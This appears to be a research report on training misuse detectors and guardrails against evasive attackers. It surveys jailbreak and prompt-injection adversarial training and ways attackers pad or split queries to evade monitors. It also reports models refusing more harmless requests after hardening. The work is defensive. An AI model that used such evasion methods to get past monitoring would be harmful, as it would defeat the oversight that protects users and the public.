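A detector can also learn to recognize the harmful purpose correctly, but only in the kinds of attack in its training data. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this weakness is common in adversarial training for language models. They study models that should refuse harmful requests, not detectors, so their results are indirect evidence here.

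They distinguish two sources of error. One is failing to find the worst small change to a training prompt, which existing methods already focus on reducing. The other is that the training prompts cover only a small fraction of the ways people might make a harmful request. They cite earlier findings that models which resisted elaborate attacks still complied when someone put the request in the past tense or translated it into another language.

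Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas most chatbots generate text from left to right. The researchers gave it harmful answers and had it fill in requests that might have led to them. They generated 1,000 requests for each kind of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 of each kind that worked best against the model they were training, 1,600 in total. During training, they also changed the numbers that represent each request to make it as effective as possible, and trained the model to refuse anyway. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to what it was before.

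Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss on real harmful requests and R_diff the same average on generated ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where ε limits the average distance between the two distributions of requests, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the averages differ by at most 0.2. The proof assumes a value for ε, and a small average loss still leaves room for rare requests that work every time. Persistent attackers look for exactly those.

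The table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from Llama-3-8B. In the rewording attack, another language model had 20 tries at rephrasing the request. The random-changes attack scrambled words, capitals and characters. "Any attack" includes two further attacks. The last column gives the model's score on XSTest, which measures how often it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

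| Training | Rewording | Random changes | Generated requests | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Changed numbers only | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT, an earlier mixed method | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated requests only | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The model remained vulnerable to random changes when trained only on generated requests, and to generated requests when trained only on changed numbers. DAT combines the two kinds of training and resists both attacks. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours with DAT, compared with 75% with MixAT.

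Hu and colleagues tested neither past-tense requests nor translations, so these results don't show that DAT protects against the simple rewordings and translations that motivated it. In the closest test, the rewording attack, DAT did slightly worse than MixAT on Llama (8% against 3%) and slightly better on Qwen (0% against 2%). With 100 behaviours, differences this small could be due to chance.

Almost all of DAT's lead comes from the attack that uses generated requests. The same method produced DAT's training data, though for a different set of behaviours. If that attack is left out, the published figures imply that the other four together succeeded on between 8% and 18% of behaviours with DAT on Llama, and on between 4% and 10% with MixAT. On Qwen, the ranges are 5–8% with DAT and 5–7% with MixAT. DAT clearly handles one broad family of natural-sounding requests better than earlier methods,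 but the evidence that it generalises to other families is weak.

The experiments on the training data are more useful for diagnosing a detector. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the generated-request attack fell from 54% to 22%. The rate in the main results is 32%, so the exact figure depends on the training settings. When they used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 requests instead of the 16 most effective, 61% of attacks succeeded rather than 22%, with both models answering harmless questions equally often. One effective request per behaviour protected the model better than 16 ineffective ones. If a detector doesn't improve with more varied data, developers should check that the added attacks work before ruling out coverage as the cause.

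### Image models beyond their training bound

Image researchers call the attacker's budget the bound, and they have long studied attackers who exceed the one used in training. Early results were discouraging. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, cite Mądry and colleagues for the finding that errors rise sharply once the test bound exceeds the training bound. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) discusses the same effect as a "robustness cliff". *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) compares several training methods and notes that they all tend towards similarly low accuracy above the training bound.

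A model that resists every large change to an image also resists every small one, but training with a very large bound may not produce that resistance on new images. In *CAT* (2020), a model trained at a large bound made almost no errors on attacked training images, but the gap between its results on training images and on new ones was wider than with a smaller bound.

Sometimes training fails altogether. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for simple linear classifiers, a large enough bound makes it optimal to give every input the same answer. It also finds that large bounds make it harder for neural networks to move away from a poor starting point during training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped making progress above a bound of about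 16/255, a change of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Starting from a model already trained at a smaller bound got past that limit.

Wang and Zhang found that the best training bound can be smaller than the test bound. They trained models with bounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 on the 0–255 scale and tested them all at 8. The model trained at 4 did best. Under one of the strongest attacks, its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 51.7% for the model trained at 8. Training at 4 also beat training at 8 on a collection of house-number photographs.

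The poor result at 12 may reflect a weak training attacker more than a large budget, because the researchers used a one-step attacker in training and saw signs of the shortcut problem again at large bounds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also notes that measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, because somebody may find a stronger attack. Stronger attacks could change the ranking of the models.

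Clarysse and colleagues explain how a larger training bound can make a model less robust when data are scarce. In their simplest case, one feature of the input determines the class, many others are random noise, and the attacker changes only the informative feature. The average values of that feature in the two classes differ by r. After training with bound ε, the model's weight on the informative feature relative to the noise is proportional to r − 2ε. With r = 12, raising ε from 0 to 4.5 reduces this relative weight to a quarter. The model becomes less sensitive to the attacker's changes, but mostly because it relies much less on the feature that determines the class.

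Clarysse and colleagues prove that errors under attack rise steadily with the training bound when there are fewer examples than noise features. They saw a similar effect on small samples of CIFAR-10 when the attacker covered part of each picture with a small black square. Adversarial training helped when there were enough training pictures.

Newer methods have made it easier to train with large bounds. *SORA* (2026) compares several fast training methods on CIFAR-10. At a training bound of 16/255, one older method collapsed to 0% accuracy under attack, while SORA reached 27.1% and another older method reached 29.2%. SORA avoids the collapse by adjusting the training attacker's step size, which suggests that the attacker, rather than the bound, caused much of the loss in accuracy. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) had already reported that a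 method using no attacked images did better than adversarial training against large attacks.

Training with a larger bound still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as SORA's training bound rose from 4/255 to 16/255. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 88.3% at 2/255 and 60.2% at 16/255. The size of the drop varies with the task and the range of bounds. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), raising the bound from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy on medical images only slightly.

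Good results against a small budget are also a poor guide to results against a larger one. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation. On a collection of handwritten digits, the substitute matched adversarial training against small changes to the images but did worse against larger ones.

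A steep fall is not inevitable, however. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attackers who could not see inside the model. Adversarially trained models did not collapse when attackers could make much larger changes to the input, and only one attack succeeded more than 30% of the time, with an extremely high limit on the size of the changes. More queries and more rounds of computation made little difference. Most of the steep falls in earlier studies came from attackers with full access to the model, which people who misuse a monitored service rarely have.

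### From changed pixels to added queries

We mostly have to reason about how far these findings apply to query histories, but the dilution example offers a rough check on some of them.

The fall in detection outside the training budget probably carries over, but it need not be sudden. The averaging detector's detection rate is 98% at 10 extra queries, 91% at 20, 60% at 50 and 37% at 90, regardless of the training budget. A sudden drop just above the training budget would therefore suggest that the detector learned traits specific to the training attacker, or that the training data was too narrow.

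The 2018 finding that a smaller training bound works better does not hold in this example. Suppose developers use training results to choose between the average, the fifth-highest score and the highest score. If they train with 10 extra queries, they would choose the average, which gives 98% detection at that budget. If they train with 390, they would choose the fifth-highest score. Compared with the average, it detects only one percentage point less at 10 extra queries, but 28 points more at 90 and 19 points more at 390. In practice the developers would also have to learn the individual scores from limited data, and training with heavy padding could make that harder.

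*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) notes that changes of 32/255 often turn a picture into something people would label differently, so a model trained to keep the old label learns the wrong one. This part of the difficulty with large image bounds doesn't arise in query histories, because padding doesn't make a harmful task harmless. But padding can still leave the detector with nothing to learn from. As the number of extra queries grows without limit, the detection rate of all three rules in the example approaches 1%, no better than flagging histories at random. This is similar to the result of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues for linear classifiers, though detection falls to that level much later with the fifth-highest score than with the average.

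The warning about scarce data may apply more directly. Clarysse and colleagues' result concerns attacks that weaken the feature that identifies the class. Padding weakens that feature for a detector that sees only a history's average score. If the detector sees each query separately, padding leaves the task queries unchanged, unless a quota forces the attacker to replace some of them. Developers with few real cases of misuse are most at risk. A thousand padded versions of 20 attack campaigns vary the padding but still include only 20 campaigns, so a detector may learn to ignore evidence that those few campaigns happen not to share.

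An adaptation of DAT to histories would also have to generate whole accounts, with realistic ordinary queries around a task that still works. Training on these accounts could help if the existing data covered too few tasks or disguises, but it could not restore evidence that the detector loses by averaging.

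## Training against costlier and more persistent attackers

More training may help if a detector has learned to recognise only the attacker it trained against, or has seen too few kinds of attack. Developers can give the simulated attackers larger or more varied effort budgets, make them better at hiding, or let them learn alongside the detector. If the detector loses evidence by averaging, none of these changes will recover it. Developers also still have to use harmless histories to reset the detection threshold after each change.

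Some of the evidence comes from training language models, rather than detectors, to resist attacks. The model has to behave correctly under attack, while a detector has to score attackers higher than other users, so the training methods carry over to detectors more easily than the results do.

### Varying the budget

The simplest change to the training loop is to draw a new limit k for each harmful history. If p is the distribution of limits, the adversarial part of the objective becomes

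$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\,\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{h'\in A_k(h)}L(\theta,h',1)\Big].$$

Drawing the limit k at random adds more lightly padded attacks to the training data. A large fixed limit also allows these attacks, but the simulated attacker returns only one history per attack, usually a heavily padded one, so the detector may be trained on few lightly padded ones.

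The distribution of k determines how often training uses low limits. If k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 200, only 3% of attacks have a limit of five or less, and half have a limit above 100. Choosing with equal probability among 0, 5, 20, 50 and 200 raises the share with a limit of five or less to 40%.

Developers can also adjust the probability of each budget during training. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, made it proportional to the model's current loss at that budget. If a detector's losses at budgets of 5, 20 and 50 were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, the next attacks would use those budgets 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. This focuses training on the budgets where the detector is weakest, but it can fail with padded histories. Attacks too heavily padded to recognise always have a high loss, so training would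 keep using them even though the detector can't learn from them.

Another option is to start with a low limit and raise it in stages, so the detector learns to recognise lightly padded attacks before training on harder ones.

Kinfu and Vidal compared these methods on a model that identifies the action in a short video, using a dataset of 13,320 videos covering 101 actions. They defined the attacker's budget as the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The table shows the share of videos the model classified correctly.

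| Budget in training | Unaltered videos | Test budget 4 | Test budget 8 | Test budget 12 | Test budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Fixed at 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Sampled from 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |
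| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

At a test budget of 15, which is larger than any used in training, the rising schedule did best and sampling came second. The fairest comparison for both is the model with a fixed budget of 12, since all three trained on changes of up to 12. The rising schedule beat the fixed-budget model at every test budget and was far more accurate on unaltered videos.

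The falling schedule did worse under attack than either fixed budget. It ended with very small changes, and the model had apparently lost much of what it had learned from larger ones. A rising schedule could instead make a detector worse at recognising unpadded attacks. Developers can guard against this by keeping some attacks from the earlier stages in the training data.

These gains came with lower accuracy on unaltered videos, which fell by 38 percentage points with sampling and by 31 with the rising schedule, compared with the model that had no adversarial training. The gap between accuracy on training videos and on new ones also widened as the budget rose. The study gives a reason to try varied budgets on query histories, but it is a few years old and concerns a very different task, so it can't show how much they would help.

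### Replacing the cap with a price

Under a cap, the simulated attacker gets the first k extra queries for nothing and can't buy any more at any price. Real attackers can usually buy more. Developers can model this by removing the cap and subtracting the attacker's cost from the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\,\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{h'\in A(h)}\big(L(\theta,h',1)-\lambda\,C(h')\big)\Big].$$

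A(h) now contains versions of the history with any number of extra queries. C(h′) is what the attacker pays for hiding, including extra queries, extra accounts and any reduction in the value of the result. λ converts dollars into units of loss. The attacker adds queries only while they raise the loss by more than λ times their cost. The cost does not depend on the detector's parameters θ, so it affects only which history the attacker chooses. The detector then learns from that history in the usual way.

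The next table shows this choice with invented losses and a price of two cents per extra query. The last three columns give the loss minus λ times the cost.

| Extra queries | Cost | Loss | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | $1 | 0.9 | **0.40** | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 200 | $4 | 1.5 | −0.50 | **1.10** | 1.46 |
| 600 | $12 | 1.9 | −4.10 | 0.70 | **1.78** |

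The attacker picks the highest value in the column, shown in bold, so it adds 50, 200 or 600 queries depending on λ. The amount of padding also changes as the detector improves. If the detector learns to recognise histories with 200 extra queries, its loss on those histories falls, and an attacker with λ = 0.1 may then do better by adding 600, which a cap of 200 would prevent.

The method depends on the developers' estimates of λ and of the attacker's prices. If λ is too high, the simulated attacker barely hides. If extra queries are free, the penalty doesn't stop the attacker from padding without limit, so developers still need an outer cap to keep the computation manageable. The penalty must also cover every kind of effort the attacker can use, such as opening more accounts.

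Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained image classifiers against attackers that were penalized for larger changes, and their results are evidence that this approach can help against new attacks. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties to train an attacker that disguises Android malware. The attacker loses one point for each change to the program and one for each failed attempt, and gains a large reward if the program gets past the detector. Against detectors of the type it had practised on, it succeeded 96.6% of the time and needed 3.6 attempts on average. An attacker that chose randomly from the same actions succeeded 62.6% of the time and needed 10. However, McFadden and colleagues trained their detectors against a version of the attacker with no penalties for attempts or changes, so their results don't show whether penalizing the attacker's effort produces a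 better detector.

### Using a stronger attacker

Those results do show how much the training attacker's skill can matter. The REPLICANT attacker disguises a malicious app by inserting pieces of code from harmless ones. Because it can only add code, the attack resembles padding a query history more closely than most attacks on images do.

McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the pieces. An earlier attacker, APG, works on one app at a time and always picks the piece that lowers the detector's score most. REPLICANT learns a general strategy from many apps through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Both attackers had access to the detector's scores in these tests.

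Each detector went through fifteen rounds of training. In every round, the researchers trained a new REPLICANT attacker against the current detector, then added every successful disguise the attacker had found during its training to the detector's training data. After five rounds, the attackers were finding far fewer new disguises, so the researchers doubled the attacker's training every five rounds. The fifteen rounds therefore took 35 units of attacker training instead of 15. Developers who keep the attacker's training constant may see few new attacks and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

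The table gives the average share of disguised apps that got past seven types of detector.

| Attacker used in training | Tested against REPLICANT | Tested against APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT protected detectors better on average than training against APG, even when the attacker was APG, but this did not hold for every detector. One let through 51.2% of APG's disguises after training against REPLICANT, compared with 46.6% after training against APG.

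McFadden and colleagues attribute the better results to more varied attacks. APG tends to reuse a small set of code pieces, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both the strength and the variety of the attacks, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Training also lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate. In the first month of testing, it fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after training against REPLICANT and to 77.3 after training against APG. The effect varied widely between detectors. One detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8 with REPLICANT, while another's improved slightly. Over three years, the detectors trained against REPLICANT averaged 29.5, slightly better than the original detectors' 26.7, though both scores are poor. F1 doesn't show how many more harmless apps the detectors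 flagged, so developers of a misuse detector would have to measure that separately.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the attacker's size. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains a chat model to resist jailbreaks instead of training a separate detector. The chat model had 7 billion parameters, and the attacker had either 7 billion or 14 billion.

| Training | Jailbreaks that worked, WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks that worked, HarmBench | Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused |
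|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| 7-billion attacker | 31.7% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| 14-billion attacker | 21.2% | 4.7% | 11.2% |

Training against the larger attacker produced a more robust model, but it refused two and a half times as many of the harmless requests. These requests resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. The two models were not compared at the same refusal rate, so some of the extra robustness may come from refusing more requests overall.

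Removing a model's safety training is not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several such models against GPT-4.1. One whose refusals had been removed by editing its internal activity succeeded on 14% of HarmBench's harmful goals with a single prompt, while their trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 79.5%. Starting with a weak attacker can also leave the defender weaker, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. When the researchers skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against the defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the results varied widely between the three runs.

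### Attackers that learn with the defender

A strong attacker becomes less useful for training once the detector has learned its methods. Developers can keep the attacks challenging by training both together, so that the attacker has to adapt each time the detector improves.

OpenAI did this on a large scale with GPT-Red, a model that learns to plant malicious instructions in material that other models read. In a smaller experiment reported in *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that kept learning throughout training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks kept out of training.

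Even without further training, an attacker that could revise its attacks after seeing the response to each attempt succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts with the same number of queries to the defender. A simulation in which every attempt starts afresh therefore underestimates persistent attackers who adapt after failed attempts.

OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist malicious instructions. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on tasks and kinds of work left out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. These results are encouraging for developers who can't simulate the strongest attackers, although many of the test attacks came from the same attacker as the training attacks. Training GPT-Red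 also took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

### Keeping past attackers

When a detector and an attacker train together, the detector may lose its defences against earlier versions of the attacker if it trains only against the newest one. Real attackers can still use the older methods. Developers can reduce this risk by saving earlier versions of the attacker and continuing to train the detector against them.

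*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that uses software tools for a user and may read malicious instructions in the tools' output. Like GPT-Red's defenders, the model learns to resist the attacks itself. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the user's task safely, loses 0.2 if it stays safe but doesn't complete the task, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds. The penalty for unfinished tasks discourages it from refusing everything.

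The model completed 51.7% of tasks safely under attack when trained without past opponents, and 54.1% when trained with past versions of both attacker and defender. Keeping past versions of only one side gave 52.2% or 52.7%, depending on which side. These figures come from a single run and the differences are small, so they are weak evidence that past opponents help.

The saved attackers helped more in the next stage. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger models, kept the cases in which those models finished the task safely, and trained their own model to imitate those cases. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 0.2%. In a controlled comparison using the same number of training examples, 9.0% of attacks succeeded after training on examples collected under fixed attacks, and 0.3% after training on examples collected under the saved attackers. Developers could also use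 the saved attackers to produce varied histories for a detector's training data, although a detector can't learn by imitating how a model completes a task.

Even the final model was less secure against repeated attempts. Four saved attackers each made two attempts on each of 1,187 cases. They had succeeded in 3 cases after one attempt and in 59 (5.0%) after all eight. If every attempt had been independent and as likely to succeed as the first, they would have succeeded in about 2% of cases. Using several attackers probably made the later attempts more effective than further attempts by the first attacker would have been.

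*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate guardrail, closer to a misuse detector, that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. During training, a language model analyzes past successes and failures and rewrites the guardrail's instructions, leaving its parameters unchanged. The attacker's instructions are improved in the same way.

To choose opponents, Man and colleagues tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. If M_ij is the share of harmful goals that attacker i achieves against guardrail j, they looked for the mixture x of attackers that solves

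$$\max_{x}\;\min_{y}\;x^{\mathsf T}My,$$

where y is a mixture of guardrails. This is the set of attackers that remains most successful even against the best response. Suppose an old attacker succeeds 20% of the time against guardrail A and 50% against guardrail B, while a new attacker succeeds 60% of the time against A and 10% against B. Anyone who tested only the new attacker would choose B and become vulnerable to the old one. The best mixture for training uses the old attacker 62.5% of the time and the new one 37.5%, which succeeds 35% of the time against either guardrail.

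The table shows how different versions performed on harmful goals that were not in the training data, with five attempts at each goal. The guardrail and the agent were both fairly small open models.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained, gives a fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
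| Untrained, explains its refusals | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Trained against an attacker that doesn't learn | 35.8% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained against past and present attackers | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Letting the attacker learn reduced attack success only when the researchers also kept the past attackers. But the untrained guardrail with a fixed refusal let through slightly fewer attacks than the fully trained one. Most of the protection came from the initial instructions, and training mainly let the guardrail explain its refusals and approve more legitimate work without helping attackers much. Each trained version comes from one run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

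Before training, the saved attackers succeeded 51.0% of the time on average on the training tasks. Most of the guardrail's improvement came in the early rounds of training. Every later update to the attacker still raised its success against the current version of the guardrail, so the guardrail had not become secure against attackers who keep learning, even on familiar tasks.

Ordinary updates can cause forgetting too. McFadden and colleagues updated their adversarially trained malware detectors with 400 new apps a month, without adding new disguises. Over three years, a fixed attacker's success rate averaged 19.4%, compared with 0.1% without updates. Adding a round of adversarial training to every update lowered the average to 0.6%, and the detectors stayed almost as accurate on ordinary apps as with normal updates. A real adversary would probably succeed more often, because this attacker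 did not learn during those years. Still, a developer who updates a detector with new customer traffic should include padded attacks in that data.

### When attackers lose variety

Once a learning attacker finds a method that works, it gets more reward from repeating that method than from exploring, so the detector may end up training against many versions of one attack. The attack success rate then falls during training while other attacks remain untested.

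Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways of presenting harmful requests. They tried two techniques that encourage a model to vary its wording. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. The narrow range of attacks may explain why 24% of prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, still worked on the model trained against the larger attacker.

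Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a single defender. Training an attacker against nine fixed defenders with different weaknesses helped, because attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, and no single method worked on all of them.

For query histories, developers could train the attacker against several detectors, such as one that averages scores and one that counts suspicious queries. They could also record where the padding comes from, where it appears in the history and how many accounts the attacker uses. If nearly all attacks in a round look alike on these measures, a fall in attack success is little evidence about other attacks. Rewarding the attacker for new strategies, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest but did not test, might help. The reward would have to depend on the attack still working, or the attacker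 could earn it with new strategies that fail.

### Testing on attack families left out of training

Varied training is useful only if it prepares the detector for attacks that were left out of it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports one of the more thorough tests of this. It trains a separate detector to spot concealed AI training from nine hardware measurements, such as power use, temperature and memory use, read once a second.

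The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. In 421 of them, they disguised AI training, for example by adding idle time, mixing it with other work or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The five rounds of attack and retraining produced 20 families of disguise.

When each family was left out of training in turn, the detector recognised an average of 95.2% of the disguised runs from families designed without studying the detector. The average was 92.2% when families that exploited weaknesses found by examining earlier versions of the detector were included. The detector recognised at least 99.6% of runs that spread the work over several chips, but less than 90% of runs in five of the 20 families. Recognition rates for the most difficult workloads ranged from 43% to 87%.

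An attacker can choose the family that works best, so the lowest results matter more than the average. If a detector recognises 99% of attacks in each of 19 families and 43% in a twentieth, the average is 96%, yet an attacker who finds the weak family gets through more than half the time. Developers should report the result for every family, lowest first.

The test may also make new attacks look easier to recognise than they are. The 20 families belong to six broader types of technique, so the training data usually still contained disguises related to the missing family. The researchers chose some of the measurements over several rounds, after seeing how earlier disguises worked, and leaving a family out of the training data doesn't undo that choice. A harder test would leave out a whole type of technique, or use new attacks designed after the detector is finished by people who don't know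 how it works.

Before the researchers added disguised runs to the training data, the detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 harmless jobs a day would have to check 306 of them. The average detection rates for missing families are hard to interpret without a false-positive rate for the same version of the detector.

McFadden and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained detectors against attackers who could use only half of the available pieces of code. With that half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on its own attacks. Its success rate rose to 91.3% as the researchers restored the remaining pieces.

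The telemetry detector may have done better because AI training uses a lot of energy and leaves physical traces that are hard to hide, whereas adding enough harmless code can overwhelm a malware detector. The tests also differed in difficulty. REPLICANT had access to the malware detector's scores and could learn to exploit the new pieces of code, while most of the telemetry disguises did not adapt to the final detector.

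The video study by Kinfu and Vidal falls between these cases. They trained a model on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, which made the video flicker. Accuracy on flickering videos rose from 42.3% to 53.1%, while accuracy on the attack types used in training rose from 0–7% to 67–80%. The test used only 100 videos, but it suggests that results on familiar attacks can greatly overstate the protection against new ones.

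For a detector of query histories, the attack families could include padding with unrelated questions, padding with questions on the same subject, spreading a task over several accounts, splitting it into smaller pieces, and working slowly. If the detector catches slow attacks well only when they are in its training data, raising the limit on extra queries is unlikely to help it catch them.

### Choosing a range of budgets

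Developers should first set a false positive rate that reviewers can handle, then train detectors with several ranges of k and compare them at that rate. They should include unpadded attacks in every range, since many real attackers will not try to hide.

How high the range should go depends on which attackers the developers expect. The next table averages the invented detection rates from the earlier table of training and test budgets over two imagined groups of attackers. All the rates assume a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the less persistent group, 80% of attackers add no queries, 10% add up to 5, 5% up to 20, 3% up to 50 and 2% up to 200. In the more persistent group, 40% add none and 15% use each of the four larger budgets.

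| Extra queries in training | Simpler attackers caught | More persistent attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 52% |
| Up to 5 | 85% | 62% |
| Up to 20 | 86% | 73% |
| Up to 50 | 83% | 78% |

A limit of 20 is best for the simpler group and 50 for the more persistent one. Attackers may also move from the first group to the second once the detector starts catching them, so developers should not rely only on past cases. If persistent attackers tend to do more harm, that is another reason to give them more weight than their share of all attackers.

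The attacker's constraints set an upper limit for the range. In the earlier example of a task with 300 queries and a quota of 100 a day, an attacker who needs the result within 30 days can send at most 2,700 extra queries from one account. Training a detector that monitors single accounts against more than that would prepare it for attacks that the quota and deadline rule out. The range should also cover the number of accounts, because the quota applies to each one separately.

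Even that limit may require too much computation, but sampling from a range of limits makes large budgets more practical. For a task of ten queries, a detector trained with a limit of 50 extra queries must read histories of up to 60 queries. Choosing equally among limits of 0, 5, 20, 50 and 200 gives an average maximum length of 65. The wider range requires only about 8% more computation if computation rises in proportion to length, but 2.7 times as much if it rises with the square of the length, as it can for some language models. Searching for the best places to put 200 extra queries would add more computation, so developers might run a thorough search on a small sample and a less intensive one on the rest.

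When these limits conflict, it makes sense to reduce the share of heavily padded attacks in training before removing them. A few may be enough to train the detector to ignore padding, with less damage to its detection of unpadded attacks. If even a small share doesn't improve detection at the chosen false-positive rate, and neither does a stronger attacker or more varied attacks, the detector probably lacks the information it needs at that budget. Developers should then stop raising the training budget and report the highest test budget at which the detector still works.

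## Choosing other measures when harder training is not enough

Some padded attacks look so much like ordinary use that no detector can reliably tell the two apart, however its developers train it. Developers then have to give the detector different evidence, limit what attackers can do with the answers, or make hiding take more effort.

### The limit on any detector

The limit depends on how much attack histories differ from harmless ones. Let P(S) be the share of attack histories that belong to some collection S, and Q(S) the share of harmless histories that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any collection can produce:

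$$d=\max_{S}\,\big[P(S)-Q(S)\big].$$

It is 0 if attackers and harmless users produce every history equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same history.

A detector's threshold divides all possible histories into those it flags and those it doesn't. If S is the collection it flags, its true-positive rate (TPR) is P(S) and its false-positive rate (FPR) is Q(S), so

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=P(S)-Q(S)\le d.$$

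A detector that makes some decisions at random averages over several such collections, and an average can't exceed the largest value. With a distance of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can therefore catch at most 31% of attacks. The same bound applies to many other problems. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) uses it for recognising AI-generated images, and *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it for attacks on privacy.

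Actual detection can be far below the limit. Suppose a detector knows only which of three kinds of history an account has:

| Kind of history | Attackers | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly technical | 50% | 20% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly unrelated | 20% | 50% |

The largest gap is 50% − 20%, so the distance is 0.3. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the detector can flag only one in twenty of the mostly technical histories, which catches 2.5% of attackers. It could come close to the 31% limit, catching 30.7%, if 30% of attackers sent a query that harmless users never send and the rest looked exactly like harmless users. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a case in which a detector exactly reaches the matching limit for AUC, 1/2 + d − d²/2, or about 0.755 at this distance.

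Nobody knows the distance for real traffic, but any detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate gives an estimated lower bound on it. In the earlier dilution example with 390 extra queries, the averaging detector caught 9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the distance was at least 0.08. The detector that used the fifth-highest score caught 28%, which raises the lower bound to 0.27. Poor results from one detector therefore don't show that the evidence is missing.

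### When padding shrinks the distance

Extra queries can make attack histories more like harmless ones. If attackers in the table pad their histories until 20% are mostly technical, 30% mixed and 50% mostly unrelated, the distance falls to 0. A detector that uses only the kind of history then catches attackers no more often than it flags harmless users. Raising the budget can't increase the smallest distance attackers can reach, because they can still use every disguise that a lower budget allows.

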